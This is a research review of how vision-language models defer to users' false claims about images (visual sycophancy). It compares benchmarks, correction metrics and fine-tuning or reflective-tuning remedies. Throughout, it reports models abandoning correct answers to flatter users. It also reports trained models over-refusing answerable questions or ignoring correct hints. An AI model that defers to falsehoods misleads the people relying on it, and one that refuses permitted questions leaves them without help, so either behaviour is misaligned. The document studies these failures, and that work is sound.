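# Training and decoding methods that teach multimodal models to correct false user premises

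## False claims about images and how correction is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents, interpret medical scans and answer questions about a camera's view. If a user asks "Why are there five ducks?" about a picture with six, the model may explain why there are five. Answering in line with a user's false claim when the image contradicts it is deference, which many papers call visual sycophancy. The better response is premise correction, in which the model tells the user that the claim is false and what the image shows. Researchers have proposed many ways to replace deference with correction. Some retrain the model, while others change how it picks its words or what the prompt contains. Comparing these methods takes some care, because a model can stop deferring without having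 learned to correct false claims.

### From an image to an answer

Most current models join two networks. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a vector for each one, and a connecting layer converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then works on a single sequence: the image tokens, the user's text, and whatever it has written so far. For every token w in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit z(w), and turns the scores into probabilities:

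p(w | image, prompt, answer so far) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

It picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

The logits depend on both the image and the prompt. In an invented example, a photograph shows three footballers, and the logits for the next word are 4 for "three" and 2 for "two". The odds are then about 7 to 1 (e² to 1) in favour of "three". If the user adds "It looks like there are two" and this raises the logit of "two" by 3, the odds become about 2.7 to 1 (e to 1) in favour of "two". The image still contributes evidence for "three", but the user's sentence outweighs it, and standard generation has no separate step that checks the sentence against the image.

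### Three forms of false claim and four replies

A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture without a cat. The open model LLaVA-1.5 correctly said there was no cat when asked whether the image contained one, but it described a cat when asked what colour the cat was.

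A leading hint is a wrong answer that the user suggests alongside an otherwise fair question. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 2,000 human-written questions about 751 images, includes an example in which models count the footballers in an image. Two models, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B, counted three players when asked the plain question but two when the prompt included the hint.

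Pushback comes after the model has answered. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces the MM-SY benchmark and uses it to test several remedies. In MM-SY, the model first picks one of four options, and the user then objects and asks for a different, wrong one.

A model can reply to any of these false claims in four ways. If the user hints that a picture of three footballers shows two, the model can go along with the user ("Two"), refuse to answer ("I can't tell from this picture"), give the right answer without mentioning the mistake ("Three"), or correct the claim ("There are three players, not two").

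An answer that leaves a false premise uncorrected is harder to classify. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a pickup truck, called it a sedan, and asked which way it was facing. GPT-5.4 replied "Toward the left." Qwen3.6-Plus said that the vehicle was a pickup truck and that it was facing left. Both gave the correct direction, and the second reply shows that a model can correct a user and still help. Ma and colleagues classed the first reply as "cooperation", along with GPT-4o's statement that a "red passenger train", which was actually green, stood on a curve. They decline to call the whole class sycophancy, since a model may have missed the mismatch or ignored it as harmless. That seems right for the truck but less so for the train, where the reply repeats the user's error. If the object is not in the image at all, as with the cat, an answer that leaves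 the premise uncorrected cannot be right.

Evaluations also need to count refusals separately. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study that compares answers to real and blank images, originally classified 75.9% of its cases as "visual sycophancy". Many of the replies to blank images were explicit refusals, in which the model said that the picture was black. The revised version counts these separately and reports 28.1% sycophancy and 47.8% refusal. The study uses "sycophancy" to mean something other than deference to a user's claim, but the same problem of miscounting refusals applies.

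### Sycophancy rate, correction rate and the gap between them

Evaluations usually begin by asking each question without a user claim. Neutral accuracy is the share of these questions that the model answers correctly. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the user makes a false claim. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right when the user makes a true claim. For models whose logits are available, Li and colleagues calculate both rates from the probabilities of the answer options. They count a sycophantic change when the wrong option is more probable than the right one after the user gives a wrong opinion, and a correction when the right option is more probable after the user gives a right opinion.

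The sycophancy rate alone is easy to game. In a hypothetical test, four models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly at first. The user then makes a false claim about each of those 70 and a true claim about each of the other 30.

| Imaginary model | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
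| Never changes its answer | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always adopts the user's answer | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adopts it on a coin toss | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually tells true claims from false | 7 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 10% | 80% | 70 |

The model in the first row has a perfect sycophancy rate because it ignores the user. The last column, the discrimination gap, is the correction rate minus the sycophancy rate in percentage points. It is zero when the model changes its answer equally often whether the user is right or wrong, and positive only when the model changes its answer more often for true claims than for false ones. The gap can be calculated for any study that reports both rates.

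LLaVA-1.5 is a real case close to the second row. Its correction rate on MM-SY was 98.6%, but its sycophancy rate was 94.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was catering to the user, and the gap of only 4 points supports this.

Published rates use different denominators, so they need checking before they are compared. Rahman and colleagues divide both kinds of change by all questions. They report that GPT-5 turned right answers into wrong ones on 5% of questions and wrong into right on 11%, with a neutral accuracy of 73%. Dividing instead by the initially right and initially wrong answers, respectively, gives a sycophancy rate of about 7%, a correction rate of about 41% and a gap of 34 points. For Janus-Pro 7B, the same conversion gives 48%, 46% and a gap of −2 points. Rounding in the published figures could shift these results by a few points. Janus-Pro, a small open model, therefore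 changed its answer about half the time whether the hint was right or wrong, while GPT-5 changed its answer much more often when the hint was right. The original correction rates, 11% for GPT-5 and 24% for Janus-Pro, would have suggested that GPT-5 responded worse to hints. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) departs further from the usual definition by counting every change of answer under disagreement as sycophancy, including changes from wrong to right.

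The gap has its own limits. A strong model gives few wrong answers to correct. LLaVA-1.5, with a neutral accuracy of 84.7% on the 1,500 questions of MM-SY, gets about 230 wrong, and these are presumably the hard ones. A method can also lower neutral accuracy. The sycophancy rate then covers only the easier questions that the model still gets right, and may fall for that reason alone. The gap also doesn't measure whether the model told the user about the mistake, so "Three" and "There are three players, not two" score the same.

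### What the common benchmarks test

Three older benchmarks recur in work on these methods, and only one of them consists mainly of false claims.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name objects that are present, and half name absent ones. The benchmark chooses the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects, or from objects that often appear together with those in the picture. The last setting is the hardest to pass by guessing from context. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts the full benchmark at 27,000 questions, with six questions per image and 500 images for each combination of three image collections and three ways of choosing absent objects. The scores are accuracy, precision,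 recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). POPE measures accuracy on the presence of objects when the question asserts nothing. The LLaVA-1.5 cat example shows that a model can get such a question right and still defer when the next question presupposes the object.

MME is a broader test of multimodal models. Papers on hallucination, the generation of content that the image does not support, often use only part of MME. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes this part as covering the existence, number, position and colour of objects, mostly through yes/no questions. Some MME prompts contain misleading information. But Qian and colleagues found that strong models handle deceptive questions fairly easily when they begin with "Is", "Are" or "Can", and they built MAD-Bench around questions that begin with "What", "How" and "Where" instead.

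MAD-Bench has 1,000 pairs of an image and a deceptive prompt. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and people filtered them. Its make-up is lopsided:

| False claim concerns | Pairs |
|---|---|
| An object that is not there | 778 |
| The scene or setting | 115 |
| Text in the image | 51 |
| The number of objects | 32 |
| An attribute of an object | 24 |

The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on absent objects. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 74.2% overall, with 77.5% on absent objects and 43.5% on attributes. There are only 24 attribute questions, so a single answer moves the attribute score by about 4 points. A response passes if the false prompt has not misled the model. GPT-4o grades the responses, and it agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 500. Helpfulness is not graded, so a model can pass by abstaining or asking for clarification as well as by saying what the image shows. In 2024,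 scores ranged from under 4% for the weakest open models to about 82% for GPT-4o and GPT-4V.

A model that objected to every question would pass a benchmark made up only of questions with false premises. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore generate questions with true premises as well as false ones in *Judge Before Answer*. They sort the premises into thirteen subtypes on three levels, from directly visible facts (objects, colours, numbers) through relations and scenes to logic and common sense.

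### Deference and correction in 2026

Rates from 2024 describe models that few people still use, but newer models have the same problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, August 2026) tested five models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The 462 questions cover clock faces, pathology images, competition mathematics with figures, and social stereotypes in photographs. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in one of five wordings. The simplest was "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. The others presented it as the user's belief, a firm conviction, an expert's judgement or the consensus of other people. The assertion accompanied the question as a leading hint in the single-turn test, and followed the model's answer as pushback in the multi-turn test, where the model's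 correct answer and reasoning remained in the conversation.

| Model | Neutral accuracy | Bare statement, single-turn | Bare statement, multi-turn | Mean of five wordings, single-turn | Mean of five wordings, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.9% | 78.9% | 68.1% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 62.9% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 66.8% | 30.8% | 40.3% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
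| Mistral-Small-4 | 46.3% | 66.8% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 65.1% | 52.7% | 31.3% | 36.9% | 10.8% |

The bare statement produced a mean answer sycophancy of 57.91% in single-turn tests and 51.69% in multi-turn tests, meaning the models gave up more than half of the answers they had just got right. The claim of expertise came second in single-turn tests, at 45.11%, and the firm conviction had the least effect, at about 24%. Four versions of the bare statement, tested on a smaller set of questions, averaged 60.4% and ranged from 47% to 68%, so its lead does not depend on one phrasing.

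Written reasoning did little to prevent sycophancy. Islam and colleagues also had three language models vote on whether the reasoning itself shifted towards the user's claim, and checked the votes against human annotators. The reasoning shifted almost exactly as often as the answer did. They then took questions on which a model had yielded to all five wordings, restored its original correct reasoning, and had it write only the answer. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on the mathematics problems, but only 31.4% on the pathology images, which call for a yes or a no.

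These rates depend on which questions a model initially answers correctly. When Islam and colleagues ran a matched comparison on the 126 questions that all five models answered correctly, rates fell by as much as 20 points in single-turn tests, although the order of the wordings stayed the same. The design also drops every initially wrong answer, so it yields no correction rate. The data therefore cannot show whether Grok-4.2-Reasoning's 10.8% under pushback reflects good judgement or a tendency to keep its answers whether they are right or wrong.

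Models also differ widely in how often they adopt false text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), which pairs abnormal images with false text, GPT-5.1 adopted the text in 92.0% of cases and Qwen3-Instruct in 14.2%.

The broadest recent figures on premise correction itself come from Ma and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 1,080 images in ten-turn conversations. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the remaining seven repeat one false description. The models corrected the false description in about 37% of those seven turns and objected to a correct description only about 1% of the time. They corrected 56% of false identities (a train called a bus), 41% of false attributes and 15% of false locations. The rate for locations stayed low when Ma and colleagues tried other wordings, but the difference between identities and attributes did not hold up.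 For half of the models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first false description and the last.

GPT-5, which resisted wrong hints well in the tests by Rahman and colleagues, corrected the user in only 7.9% of the false-premise turns, compared with about 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 can do well on one test and poorly on the other because a wrong description of the truck, unlike a wrong hint, often has no direct bearing on the answer. A method that improves one of these measures therefore does not necessarily improve the other.

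## Fine-tuning on false premises and their corrections

The most direct way to teach a model to correct false premises instead of deferring to them is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to reproduce written target replies. Here, the training examples pair false premises with the replies the model should give. Supervised fine-tuning is also the baseline for methods that train a model to reason first. The result depends heavily on the mix of questions in the training set, which can make a model accept every premise or object to every premise.

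### How a training example works

An invented example uses a photograph of three footballers in red shirts. Making and using it takes five steps:

1. Take the image together with a record of what it shows: three players, red shirts, a ball.
2. Write a question that takes something false for granted, such as "What are the two footballers wearing?"
3. Write the target reply: "There are three footballers, not two, and they are wearing red shirts."
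4. Mix the example with ordinary ones, which have true premises and targets that simply answer.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that the target replies become more probable.

Researchers usually leave steps 2 and 3 to a language model. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early training set of this kind, LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 wrote its 400,000 instructions, which cover 16 tasks, from text alone. For most images, that text gave the positions of about 21 regions and a caption for each, taken from the annotated collection Visual Genome. Ten expert annotators checked 500 examples and found 91% of the instructions appropriate to the image and 85% of the replies acceptable.

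Step 5 minimises a loss. For a target reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with the sum running over the tokens of the reply.

The user's false sentence is part of the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict it. At each position in the response, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit z(w) is p(w) − 1 for the target token and p(w) for every other token. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it raises the target token's logit and lowers all the others, especially those of tokens with high current probability.

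If the model gives "They" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of its reply and gives "There", the target's first word, a probability of 0.05, then "There" adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The slopes of the loss with respect to the words' logits are −0.95 for "There" and +0.90 for "They". Once "There" reaches a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.1 to the loss.

Most projects leave the bulk of the weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. Liu and colleagues used LoRA on the language model of mPLUG-Owl-7B. In MiniGPT4-7B, they trained only the layer that converts image features into the language model's format.

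### Why true premises alone teach acceptance

People mostly ask about things that are in the image. In ordinary training data, the reply to "What colour is the dog?" names a colour, and every such example slightly lowers the probability of opening with "There is no dog". Nothing in the data raises it again. A model that checks for the dog before naming its colour has the same loss on these examples as one that doesn't check, so training doesn't reward checking.

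Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove a related result about models that answer questions about blank or unrelated images. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image altogether. The difference in loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow and the rest are green, a model that never looks at the picture gives up at most 0.2 nats per question about their colour. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that the loss doesn't depend at all on replies to inputs that are missing from the training data. They suggest that a model then answers as if it had seen the most likely image for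 the question.

The second point also applies to false premises. If the training set contains none, the loss does not determine how the model replies to them. A model can therefore accept a false premise after training, but this does not mean that every model will accept every one.

LISA, an image segmentation model derived from LLaVA, outlines whatever object the user describes. Training sets for this task consist almost entirely of descriptions that fit something in the picture. In *See, Say, and Segment*, Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023) tested LISA on descriptions of which about half were false, and it produced an outline for every false one. LLaVA-1.5, which lacked the segmentation training, rejected 58.8% of the false descriptions when it screened descriptions for LISA. Wu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while a model learns a new one. The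 gap may also be wider because LISA had learned to answer almost any request with "Sure" and an outline, and because LLaVA-1.5 had the easier task of judging whether the object was present.

### Why false premises alone teach objection

Conversely, if a training set contains only false premises, objecting is always correct, so training again doesn't require the model to use the visual input.

Liu and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no answers by changing the training ratio of positive instructions, which fit the image, to negative ones, which do not. A model trained only on positives got fewer than 10% of the negatives right, while one trained only on negatives got over 90% of the negatives right but only 10% of the positives. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models would score close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on two positives for every negative gave 95% on positives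 and between 50% and 60% on negatives. Equal numbers gave 92% on positives and over 80% on negatives, the best balance of the ratios tried.

A more recent experiment found the same effect with open-ended replies. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) introduced KoNA, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. These include requests with false premises, questions about details hidden from view or facts that no image could settle, tasks the model can't perform, and unsafe requests. Most training examples are compound questions, in which one part needs an objection and another can be answered. For example, "In front of the four elephants, what large object lies on the ground?" is such a question if the image shows a different number of elephants.

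| Training | InternVL3-2B, fully answerable questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fully answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning without answerable examples | 38% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning with answerable examples | 60% | 64% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 70% | 71% |

Fine-tuning without answerable examples halved the number of answerable questions that InternVL3-2B answered properly. The main recipe included only 100 answerable examples among its 1,200, and these recovered more than half of the loss. A short reinforcement-learning stage recovered most of the rest.

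The compound format did not prevent the damage, even though every compound question includes a part that can be answered. The models had apparently learned to treat every question as flawed. The best ratio of true to false examples depends on the purpose. Wu and colleagues used nine true descriptions for every false one in their main training data because they also wanted to preserve segmentation.

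### What the false premises contain

LRV-Instruction has three kinds of negative instruction. The first mentions an object, activity or attribute that isn't in the picture. The second gives a wrong attribute to something that is there, such as the wrong colour for a woman's clothes. The third changes a fact in the caption of a news picture or chart, such as a name, date or event. With GPT-4 grading accuracy out of 10, the original mPLUG-Owl scored 4.2 on the first kind and about 2.5 on each of the other two. After training on LRV-Instruction, it scored 8.9 on the first kind, 6.5 on the second and 6.3 on the third.

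To make the false premises in their FP-RefCOCO datasets close to the truth, Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to change one element of a true description, producing "a dog on the desk" or "a cat below the chair". Older datasets inserted a random object, such as "a pizza on the chair" for a picture of a cat on a chair. The FP-RefCOCO datasets pair each false description with the true one, which serves as the correction.

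In *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues started from a list of possible mistakes. Their pipeline first asks Qwen2.5-VL-72B whether an image contains a premise of a given type. If so, the model writes a short caption around that premise. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then replaces the premise with a false one and writes a question that states the falsehood in passing while asking about something else. A matching question keeps the true premise. The table lists the subtypes in the resulting dataset, JBA, with one model's results on each level before and after training:

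| Level | Subtypes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Existence, visual attributes, number, state, text, meaning of symbols | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotion, scene | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, common sense | 84.3% | 86.8% |

The percentages are the shares of questions for which the model correctly judged whether the premise was true. Despite its name, the reasoning level was the easiest for every model tested. This may be because a model can often spot a premise that violates common sense from the wording alone.

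The wording could give false premises away on the other levels as well. A language model asked to write something false may use certain words or odd combinations more often, and a vision-language model could learn to spot those patterns instead of checking the image. TIDE, a method from Ahmed and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. It pairs each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for instance) and a wrong image from a different domain. The model is trained to answer when given the proper image and to refuse when given any of the other three. Since the question is the same in all four cases, the model has to use the image to choose its reply.

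### How much the models improved

Fine-tuning on LRV-Instruction raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 55% to 78% on the MME questions whose right answer is "no". Accuracy also rose from 62% to 69% on the questions whose right answer is "yes", so the model had not simply become more likely to answer "no". However, the new data replaced part of the original training data and covered more kinds of task. Liu and colleagues credit that variety for the gain on the "yes" questions, and it may also have contributed to the gain on the "no" questions.

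On the POPE test of object presence, training improved accuracy less when the absent objects were more plausible. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were random, from 57% to 73% when they were common ones, and from 60% to 65% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. On the last set, the accuracy and F1 score (0.73) imply that the trained model still answered yes for roughly two thirds of the absent objects.

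Wu and colleagues' model, SESAME, combines LLaVA-1.5-7B with a segmentation model. It is meant to detect whether a described object is present, tell the user if it isn't, and outline it if it is. The training mix had seven parts FP-RefCOCO data, two parts ordinary visual questions and one part questions about random absent objects. The FP-RefCOCO data had nine true descriptions for every false one, so corrections made up only about 7% of the training examples.

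| System | False descriptions rejected | True descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as a filter, then LISA | 58.8% | 94.6% |
| SESAME | 67.9% | 96.6% |

Fine-tuning SESAME improved on the filter in the second row by nine points for false descriptions and two for true ones, but SESAME still failed to detect a third of the false descriptions. On ordinary segmentation tests without false descriptions, it scored 0.2 to 1.8 points below LISA.

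SESAME's corrections improved more clearly. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how closely each suggested description matched a true description of the same object. SESAME scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the three datasets, and untrained LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.35 and 0.55. The abstract describes the feedback as "judged helpful up to 67% of the time", but a similarity score of 0.67 does not mean that 67% of replies were helpful.

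The gain on JBA was smaller. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and coherent reasoning. Overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. This increase and the two precision figures they publish imply that the model caught about 70% of the false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly objected to about 11% of the true ones, down from 12%. They report no results for fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear which stage helped.

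KoNA produced the largest improvement in correction. InternVL3-2B corrected the false premise and answered the rest of a compound question in 10% of cases before training and 82% after. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share rose from 9% to 72%. GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025, reached 14% without special training. Fine-tuning accounts for InternVL3-2B's gain, since the model had already reached 82% before reinforcement learning.

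All four projects tested their models at least partly on questions produced the same way as the training questions. The small models' lead over GPT-5 therefore reflects practice with the question format and expected style of reply, as well as any better checking of premises.

### Fine-tuning against leading hints

The same procedure works for leading hints, with the right answer as the target. *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned twelve open models of 2.8 to 34 billion parameters on only 2,000 examples, chosen from questions where hints had often misled models. Half contained explicit hints, such as "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. The other half contained implicit hints written by GPT-4o, such as a note that blue buses are rare in cities when the picture shows a blue bus.

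Averaged over the twelve models, the sycophancy rate fell from about 70% to 7% for explicit hints and from about 83% to 33% for implicit ones. The starting rates are high partly because every test question had already misled at least six of these models. Accuracy without hints rose by about five points. Training on explicit hints alone did little to reduce sycophancy with implicit ones.

The correction rate also fell. Before training, across nine standard benchmarks, the models abandoned 65% of their right answers after a wrong hint and corrected 83% of their wrong answers after a right one, a discrimination gap of 18 points. After training, Dang and colleagues report that these rates were 7.0% and 15.6% on another benchmark, SEED-Bench, a gap of 8.6 points. The gaps aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ, but the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain a drop in the correction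 rate from 83% to 16%. The models seem to have learned mainly to disregard hints, including correct ones.

Dang and colleagues count both kinds of change as signs of uncertainty, so a model that ignores every hint scores very well. As with premises, a training set needs true hints as well as false ones for the model to learn to tell them apart.

### Refusing or correcting

Fine-tuning can teach a model either to refuse a question with a false premise or to correct the premise. Refusing only requires the model to detect that something is wrong, while correcting also requires it to identify what the image shows.

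The wording of the target response affects what the loss can teach. A standard refusal has the same words for every image, so once the model has begun one, it can predict the rest without using the image. In a correction such as "There are three footballers, not two", the word "three" depends on the image, and the model can predict it reliably only by counting the footballers.

Training on refusals changes behaviour quickly. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples. They tested the models on 900 questions that cannot be answered from the image, 188 of which contain false premises.

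| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Replies after training that both refuse and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 17.7% |

The last column shows that many replies combined refusal language with an attempted answer. The share was highest, at 30.8%, when the prompt also told InternVL3-2B to refuse if the evidence was insufficient. These models had learned to write a refusal more reliably than to withhold the answer. A mixed reply can still be the right response to a false premise, as when a model objects to "two footballers" and then describes the red shirts.

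Suresh and colleagues found no sign that the models had begun to refuse everything. None of the trained versions refused to describe any of the 176 test images, and accuracy on a general benchmark did not change detectably. But an open request for a description has no premise to doubt, so specific questions with true premises are a harder test. KoNA's models did worse on such questions when trained without answerable examples.

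How often refusal-trained models wrongly refuse questions can also vary by chance. Across ten base models, TIDE lowered the share of blank or wrong images that the model treated as real evidence from 45–88% to 3–18%. But four training runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, produced models that refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the right image. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the benefit to the swapped images, because general refusal training did not produce it in further experiments.

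Corrections bring a different risk, because the model can replace the user's mistake with its own. One of KoNA's trained models correctly rejected the claim that the word on a man's T-shirt was "SHIW", but then misread the actual word, "SHOW", as "SHUW".

A model can also learn to correct false premises by manipulating words. In an early version of SESAME, every rejection had to include an alternative. When asked for the left bookshelf in a picture without any bookshelves, this version replied that there was a right one. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had often created false descriptions by swapping left and right, so swapping them back was usually correct. A correction that can be predicted from the question in this way has no advantage over a standard refusal. To address this, Wu and colleagues added the questions about random absent objects, whose target answer simply states that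 the object isn't there. They illustrate the problem with the bookshelf example and report, without giving a figure, that corrections scored lower when they left these questions out.

### Training on descriptions instead of questions

Another option is to remove the premise from the training prompt. *Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CaptionOPD, which is mainly meant to improve the perception of small details. It builds on the observation that models often recognise such details better in an enlarged crop than in the full image.

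The method uses two copies of one model and no written target replies. The student receives the full image with a red box around a region, and the teacher receives an enlarged crop of that region. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's at the same point. Training also slowly moves the teacher's weights towards the student's. This is on-policy distillation, because the student learns from corrections to its own text.

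Earlier versions of this technique used a question written for each region, always about an object that was present, so the training set had only true premises. CaptionOPD replaces these questions with eleven prompts that are the same for all images. One is for a general description of the region, and the other ten are about aspects such as colours, text, materials and layout. Test images have no red box, so after the student writes a general description, training removes the box from its image and leaves the first sentence, which usually names the object, out of the loss. The student then has to find the object from its own words.

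Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on 6,241 image regions, with eight replies per region. The average score on eight tests of detailed perception rose from 59.7 to 67.3 for the 4B model and from 61.1 to 71.6 for the 9B model. The best method that trained on questions, using the same images, reached 66.4 for the 4B model and 69.5 for the 9B model.

The evidence on false premises consists only of examples. In the main examples, users ask about a bicycle when the picture shows a scooter, a real dog when it shows a figurine, and oranges when it shows strawberries. Three models trained on questions describe the object the user named, while CaptionOPD's model identifies the object shown and rejects the premise. Shen and colleagues do not report how often models accept or correct false premises, and none of their 16 benchmarks is built around them.

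The examples also don't establish why the model trained with CaptionOPD rejects false premises. They do not include the original Qwen3.5-9B, which might have rejected the same ones. In that case, CaptionOPD would have preserved an ability that training on questions damages, much as LISA's training damaged LLaVA's. Better visual perception is another possible explanation, since a model that clearly recognizes a scooter is better placed to reject a question about a bicycle. Some of the fixed prompts also contain assumptions, such as the prompt to choose a repeated part and count it, and the prompt to name an item attached to the object or resting on it. These prompts assume less than a question about a particular bicycle, but the first would still have a false premise if the region had no repeated part.

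## Training models to reason about a claim before answering

Fine-tuning a model to resist wrong hints can make it ignore right ones too. One proposed remedy is to train the model to write out its reasoning about the user's claim before answering. In supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn to imitate reasoning it is given, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own and is rewarded when the answer is right. Written reasoning alone does not prevent deference. In Islam and colleagues' tests on pathology images, the most affected model's reasoning shifted towards the user's false claim in 95.7% of cases under pushback.

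### Describing the image, then judging the opinion

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sycophantic Reflective Tuning (SRT), which trains a model to write each reply in three parts: a description of the image, a reflection on whether the user's opinion is misleading or corrective, and a conclusion. If the user hints that a picture of three footballers shows two, the model should describe three players, note that the hint conflicts with that description, and conclude that there are three.

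The description comes first because of an earlier experiment in which Pi and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions. The share of answers that models changed after the user gave an opinion fell from 8.7% to 2.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 12.4% to 7.5% for GPT-4o. Pi and colleagues infer that models are less confident about images than about text, so putting the image into words should make them harder to sway. But their descriptions all included the answer. A model that writes its own description can misread the image, and it may repeat the user's mistake because the user's opinion is already in the prompt.

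The training set, SRT-30K, takes its questions from eight existing collections:

| Kind of question | Collections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | GQA, COCO | 20,200 |
| Charts, documents and book covers | ChartQA, OCR-VQA, DocVQA | 8,100 |
| Geometry, diagrams and synthetic scenes | GeoQA+, AI2D, CLEVR | 2,500 |

GPT-4o-mini added misleading and corrective user opinions to these questions and wrote the three-part replies. The opinion either follows the question as a hint or comes as pushback after a first answer, which may be wrong. Pi and colleagues leave that first answer out of the loss so the model doesn't learn to reproduce any errors in it.

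### Fewer answers lost, and fewer corrected

Pi and colleagues tested the trained models on yes/no questions from eleven parts of MME. The hints were tentative ("I think the answer is" followed by an option, "but I'm really not sure"), and the pushback was a request to answer again, with no reason given. They compared SRT with plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to give only the right answer, and with two variants on Qwen2-VL-7B. One variant trains the model to write the description and conclusion without the reflection. The other prompts the untrained model for all three parts.

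| Model | Method | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.00% | 34.39% | 21.4 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.18% | 5.6 |
| | SRT | 3.47% | 28.86% | 25.4 |
| | SRT without reflection | 1.56% | 10.22% | 8.7 |
| | Three parts by prompt only | 35.10% | 60.04% | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.34% | 41.73% | 22.4 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.17% | 1.6 |
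| | SRT | 6.61% | 25.2% | 18.6 |

Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated sycophancy, but the models also stopped accepting corrections. SRT avoided most of that damage on Qwen2-VL-7B, where the gap between acceptance of true claims and acceptance of false ones rose by 4 points. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap fell by almost 4 points because the model's acceptance of true claims dropped more than its acceptance of false ones. Much of SRT's lower sycophancy rate therefore comes from models responding less to user opinions in general.

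The gap is a difference in points, so it tends to shrink when a model changes fewer answers, even if the remaining changes are well chosen. A hypothetical case shows the effect of these rates more clearly. Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and the user contradicts every answer, wrongly for the 80 and rightly for the other 20. At the rates above, Qwen2-VL-7B would end with about 76 right answers untrained, 81 after plain fine-tuning and 83 after SRT. LLaVA-1.5-7B would end with about 73, 80 and 80. After SRT, the Qwen model would therefore do slightly better than its original 80 by listening to the user, while the LLaVA model would do just as well by ignoring the user.

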